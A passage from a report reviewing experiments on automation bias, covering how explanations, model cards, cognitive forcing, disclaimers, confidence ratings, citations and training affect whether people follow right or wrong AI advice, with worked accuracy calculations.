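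Each text explained how to read a chart, but the researchers had also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to end it with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit board therefore told participants how much heat maps had improved inspectors' accuracy. A reader could reasonably trust the AI more after learning this without understanding the heat map any better. The circuit board had the largest increase in rated understanding, 0.53 points, and one of the two largest increases in trust.

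### More agreement without better judgement

Mishra and colleagues measured how people act on written explanations when the advice is right and when it is wrong. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which had assessed the photographs and details together. For every participant, the AI was right about 12 of the cars and wrong about four.

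Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. These work like a very coarse feature importance display with two inputs. Others saw written reasons for the AI's verdicts, and a final group saw both.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
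| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| With written reasons | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The group with both additions made about five more correct decisions in every 100 than the group with only the overall verdict. They did better because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points, so counting correct decisions alone could have wrongly suggested that the richer interface improved people's judgement. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have made 75% of the decisions correctly, more than any of the four groups did.

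The same change in behaviour would do harm with a worse AI. Compared with the overall verdict alone, the two additions together raised the acceptance of right advice by 9.6 points and of wrong advice by 8.4. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, accuracy improves only when

$$9.6a > 8.4(1-a)$$

which means that $a$ must be above about 47%. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 30% of the time, they would make three fewer correct decisions in every 100.

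The written reasons may have been somewhat better than the separate verdicts. Across both versions of the verdict, they raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose only from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could easily be due to chance. But the experiment included far fewer wrong verdicts than right ones, and a direct test did not show that the reasons affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. Mishra and colleagues therefore do not treat this as evidence that the reasons helped people recognise mistakes. They cite a similar result from an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which feature importance led people to adopt more right advice but did not change how often they overrode wrong advice.

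When the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed, showing them raised participants' acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts differed, showing them had almost no effect. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation of the AI's advice, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so the same mistake could appear in both.

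In many real systems, disagreement between sources probably predicts errors, and ignoring it would do more harm than it did here. People might learn to take disagreement seriously if they found out when the AI was wrong, but the participants in this experiment never found out.

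## How a card could improve a decision, compared with other measures against automation bias

A model card can improve individual decisions if it identifies a group of cases in which the user is more accurate than the AI. Suppose a user answers 70% of yes-or-no cases correctly, an AI answers 75% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the AI is right 56% of the time. A user who knows only these averages, and cannot tell which of their own answers are doubtful, does best by always following the AI, which gives 75% accuracy.

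Now suppose a card adds that the AI is right 90% of the time in group A, which makes up 62.5% of cases, and only 50% of the time in group B. Its average is still 75%. But in group B it does no better than a coin toss, so the user should decide alone there and follow the AI in group A:

$$0.625 \times 90\% + 0.375 \times 70\% = 82.5\%$$

| | Correct decisions | Overreliance | Underreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
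| Always decide alone | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Always follow the AI | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the AI in group A, decide alone in group B | 82.5% | 47.5% | 7.5% |

(Someone who always decides alone still has an overreliance of 30%, because they sometimes make the same mistake as the AI.)

The gain depends on how accurate the AI is in its weaker group. If it were right 80% of the time in group A and 67% in group B, its average would again be 75%, but the card would raise the user's accuracy by only about one percentage point. If it were right more than 70% of the time in both groups, the user should always follow it, and the breakdown would not help. To use the breakdown, users also need a fair idea of their own accuracy, which no card can supply.

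In this example, putting a case in the wrong group lowers the chance of deciding it correctly by 20 percentage points, whichever group it belongs to. Someone who misplaces 37.5% of cases does no better than by always following the AI, and someone who guesses the group at random decides only 72.5% of cases correctly.

### Why a useful card might still fail

To gain the full 7.5 percentage points, a user needs a card that reports results by group. The user must then read and remember the results, recognise which group a case belongs to, and act on that knowledge. Researchers have tested some of these steps much more than others.

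| Step | Evidence that it fails |
| --- | --- |
| The card reports results by group | Well documented. In the audits, most cards gave no evaluation results. |
| The user reads and remembers the results | Mostly conjecture. Some people in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues forgot which colleges were for women, but no experiment appears to have varied the time between reading a card and deciding. |
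| The user recognises the group | Partly tested. Without a chart of women's colleges, disclosing the bias did not significantly help people in the loan experiment to notice it. |
| The user acts on it | Tested, with mixed results. People in the loan experiment who noticed the bias did not always decide more fairly. |

Even moderate losses at each step leave little benefit. If a good card reaches a group of users, and 70% manage each of the remaining three steps, only about a third will manage all three. The average gain then falls from 7.5 percentage points to 2.6. By the earlier sample-size formula, an experiment with 15 cases per person would need nearly 300 people in each group to detect a gain that small reliably.

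In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested the last step with 32 doctors, nearly all still in training. The doctors chose between two treatments for each of 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They chose first after seeing the results of a clinical trial, again after seeing a model's prediction for that patient, and finally after learning whether the model's training data had included similar patients and how well the model had performed in external validation.

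In one scenario, the model contradicted the trial and 23 of the 32 doctors switched to the treatment it favoured. They then learned that the model had not been trained on patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. In another scenario, a smaller shift towards the treatment the model favoured did reverse after the same disclosure.

Few doctors changed their minds even though the researchers told them directly that the patient was outside the training data, so forgetting the card or failing to recognise the group can't explain the result. But staying with the model was not clearly a mistake. It had done well in validation, and the patient would also have been ineligible for the clinical trial, so the doctors had no reliable evidence for either treatment. The order may also have mattered, since the doctors committed themselves before they learned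 about the training data. One of them took the disclosure as a reason for trust: "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." This is only one remark, and no experiment has isolated apparent honesty as a cause of trust.

There is also evidence that the whole sequence can work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped them find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. The study is close to the two-group example and is probably the best reason to think a well-written limitations section could reduce automation bias.

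### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other measures act while the user is making a decision, so the user doesn't have to remember a document. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, each with at least 30 participants. Explanations of a single recommendation had more effect than explanations of the model's design and overall performance, which are closer to what a card contains. They improved performance in one study and raised agreement with the AI in another. But only two of the 45 studies measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice, and only two took place in real clinics.

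*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people before they accept advice automatically. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: making people wait for the AI's recommendation, showing it only if they asked, and having them decide first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues report in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) that deciding first reduced overreliance more than an explanation did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

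Spillner and colleagues then ran their own experiment and got the opposite result. They asked 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others made a first decision before seeing it.

People who decided first accepted more wrong recommendations (p = 0.001). Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, which corresponds very roughly to accepting 56% instead of 45%. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8 for the others. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of making a first decision left people more open to advice, but did not test this. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may partly reflect something particular about the students in those cases.

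The participants were in much the same position as the user in the two-group example. Those who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction. The AI and the final decisions were each right 73% of the time. The published averages imply that participants followed about half of the wrong advice and rejected about 18% of the right advice. They matched the AI's accuracy without just copying it, but they could not tell well enough when to overrule it. Deciding first ensures that users have their own opinion, but gives them no new information about whether the AI is right.

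Results elsewhere are just as mixed:

- Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often.
- *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.
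- One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians performed better if they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a trial of a diagnostic system with 70 clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that using the AI for a first opinion and using it for a second opinion both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Working together was not clearly better than using the AI alone.

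### Warnings and confidence ratings

A disclaimer is easy to add and takes no extra time, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and least consistent effects of the measures they reviewed. In one randomised trial, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The general warning that Vicente and Matute tested had similarly inconsistent effects.

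Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer beside the AI's advice. Others saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the measures generally did not improve appropriate reliance. The invented example at the start of the report shows the same pattern, with people becoming warier of both right and wrong advice. Some participants also became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

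Telling people how confident the AI is about each answer seems more promising, because the figure varies from case to case. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six aids for people choosing meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with one of the aids. Before they saw an aid, they gave up 94 of the 203 correct answers they had given alone on questions the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's confidence improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Neither questions that prompted people to reflect on the suggestion (p = 0.30) nor asking people to enter their own confidence (p = 0.67) improved it significantly. With only 18 people per aid, the experiment can't establish that showing the AI's confidence works better than prompting reflection.

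A confidence rating can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

When a model is overconfident, other models can rate its answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested this with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also received a *nudge*, a cue that steers behaviour without removing any options. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average rating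 from three language models from different families.

Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benchmark figure is the sort of information a model card contains, but the traffic light is not. The traffic light seems more likely to have raised the scores, since the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases. This is conjecture, because the doctors received both together.

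The benefit could be smaller in a clinic. Half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so a nudge that made doctors warier of everything would have done less harm than it would with a model that is usually right. The overall score does not show how much good advice the doctors rejected. The inserted errors may also have been easier for the other models to detect than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

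### Citations and fact-checking

Citations let users check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors an assistant called CORA, which searches medical literature and cites its sources. For each of 16 questions, the doctors gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then made a final choice.

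Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

| | Thought a source supported CORA | Thought no source supported CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
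| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors resisted nearly all of CORA's wrong advice when no source seemed to support CORA, but they also rejected its correct advice in 33 of the 50 cases where they needed it. When a source seemed to support CORA, they took much more of its correct advice but gave up a correct answer of their own in 15 of 23 cases.

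These figures don't show that citations caused the difference, because every doctor saw citations. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to think that a source supported it. Still, the doctors' judgements about support were useful on the whole. CORA was right in 92.9% of questions where most doctors judged that a source supported its answer, and in 65.8% where most judged that none did. But CORA's wrong answers were very persuasive when doctors thought a source supported them.

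Software can do some of this checking. *Atomic fact-checking* splits a language model's answer into individual claims and compares each with reliable sources. According to an abstract for the 2025 meeting of ASTRO, a US society for radiation oncology, one such system caught 50% of the invented statements and 58% of the inaccuracies in answers about cancer treatment. It improved the answer as a whole in 42% of cases.

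A checker that caught half of the AI's errors would be valuable if it raised few false alarms. The AI in the two-group example gives 25 wrong recommendations in every 100. If a checker flagged half of these and none of the right ones, the user could reject every flagged recommendation, follow the rest and make 87.5 correct decisions, compared with 82.5 with the card. If the checker also flagged a tenth of the right recommendations, the user would do best by deciding the flagged cases without the AI, and would get 81.5 right. The checker would then be about as useful as the card, although its user wouldn't have to remember anything. In both cases the user follows the 12.5 wrong recommendations that the checker missed, and may be even less likely to question them than without a checker.

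### Training doctors to question the AI

If doctors follow wrong advice because they don't know how AI fails, teaching them should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate their output critically, which is far more than any model card could teach.

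The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
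| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, their reasoning scores on the other three differed by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

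The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it. The drop in scores also overstates automation bias somewhat, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases and part of the difference may come from the other group lacking that help. Separating this from the effect of wrong advice would require a group without any AI.

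In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, general knowledge of AI either had no effect on clinicians' performance or harmed it. People might learn more from experience with a particular model than from a course about AI in general. In the aircraft game, a practice round reassured players about the automatic mode. In the melanoma study by Ventura and colleagues, calibration was more closely related to the cases people saw than to the introductions. But people can be reassured without learning to spot errors, which probably requires feedback. None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

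### Cards for buyers and auditors

A model card may be more useful to a hospital's purchasing committee than to a doctor with a minute to spare, because the committee has weeks to read it and can ask the developer for missing results. Hussain and colleagues found that 20 of the 32 doctors in their study could not correctly describe a check on the model's reliability that they had just read about. The researchers therefore recommend that regulators screen models beforehand and that software display a warning when a model is unsuitable for a patient, so that safety does not depend on every clinician appraising every model.

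A hospital buying the software can get the benefit of the two-group card without asking doctors to remember it. If group B is patients over 80, for example, the hospital can set the software to show no recommendation for them. Doctors who follow the AI for everyone else will then get 82.5% of cases right, even if they have not read the card. The hospital can also check what share of its own patients belong to each group. If 80% belong to group B, the AI would be right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the doctors on their own, and the hospital should not use it for everyone.

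An auditor can also test whether the card's claims are true. Few doctors see enough patients from group A in a week to check a claim that the model is 90% accurate for that group, but an auditor can run the model on a thousand old records. Even a vague card helps somewhat, because the auditor can see from it which results to ask for.

Organisations also have legal reasons to do this work themselves. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. They conclude that responsibility depends on how organisations verify what their AI produces, and that disclosing that it may be wrong gives limited protection. A hospital that puts a model card on its intranet and leaves the checking to its doctors might also be held responsible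 for the AI's errors.

Model cards could plausibly help buyers choose better models, but nobody appears to have tested this with hospitals or companies. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy figures did move people towards better systems. But the students who reviewed AutoML packets became much more willing to deploy a model after seeing a diagram that had little to do with its quality. Purchasing committees may be more careful than students, but they still depend on developers to report the groups for which a model performs badly.

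Better purchasing would also not necessarily reduce automation bias. Suppose a card leads a hospital to replace a model that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and doctors become less vigilant as a result. In every 100 cases, they used to follow 18 of 25 wrong recommendations, and now they follow 9 of 10. The share of wrong recommendations they follow, which is the usual measure of automation bias, has risen from 72% to 90%, but the number of patients harmed by wrong advice has probably halved.
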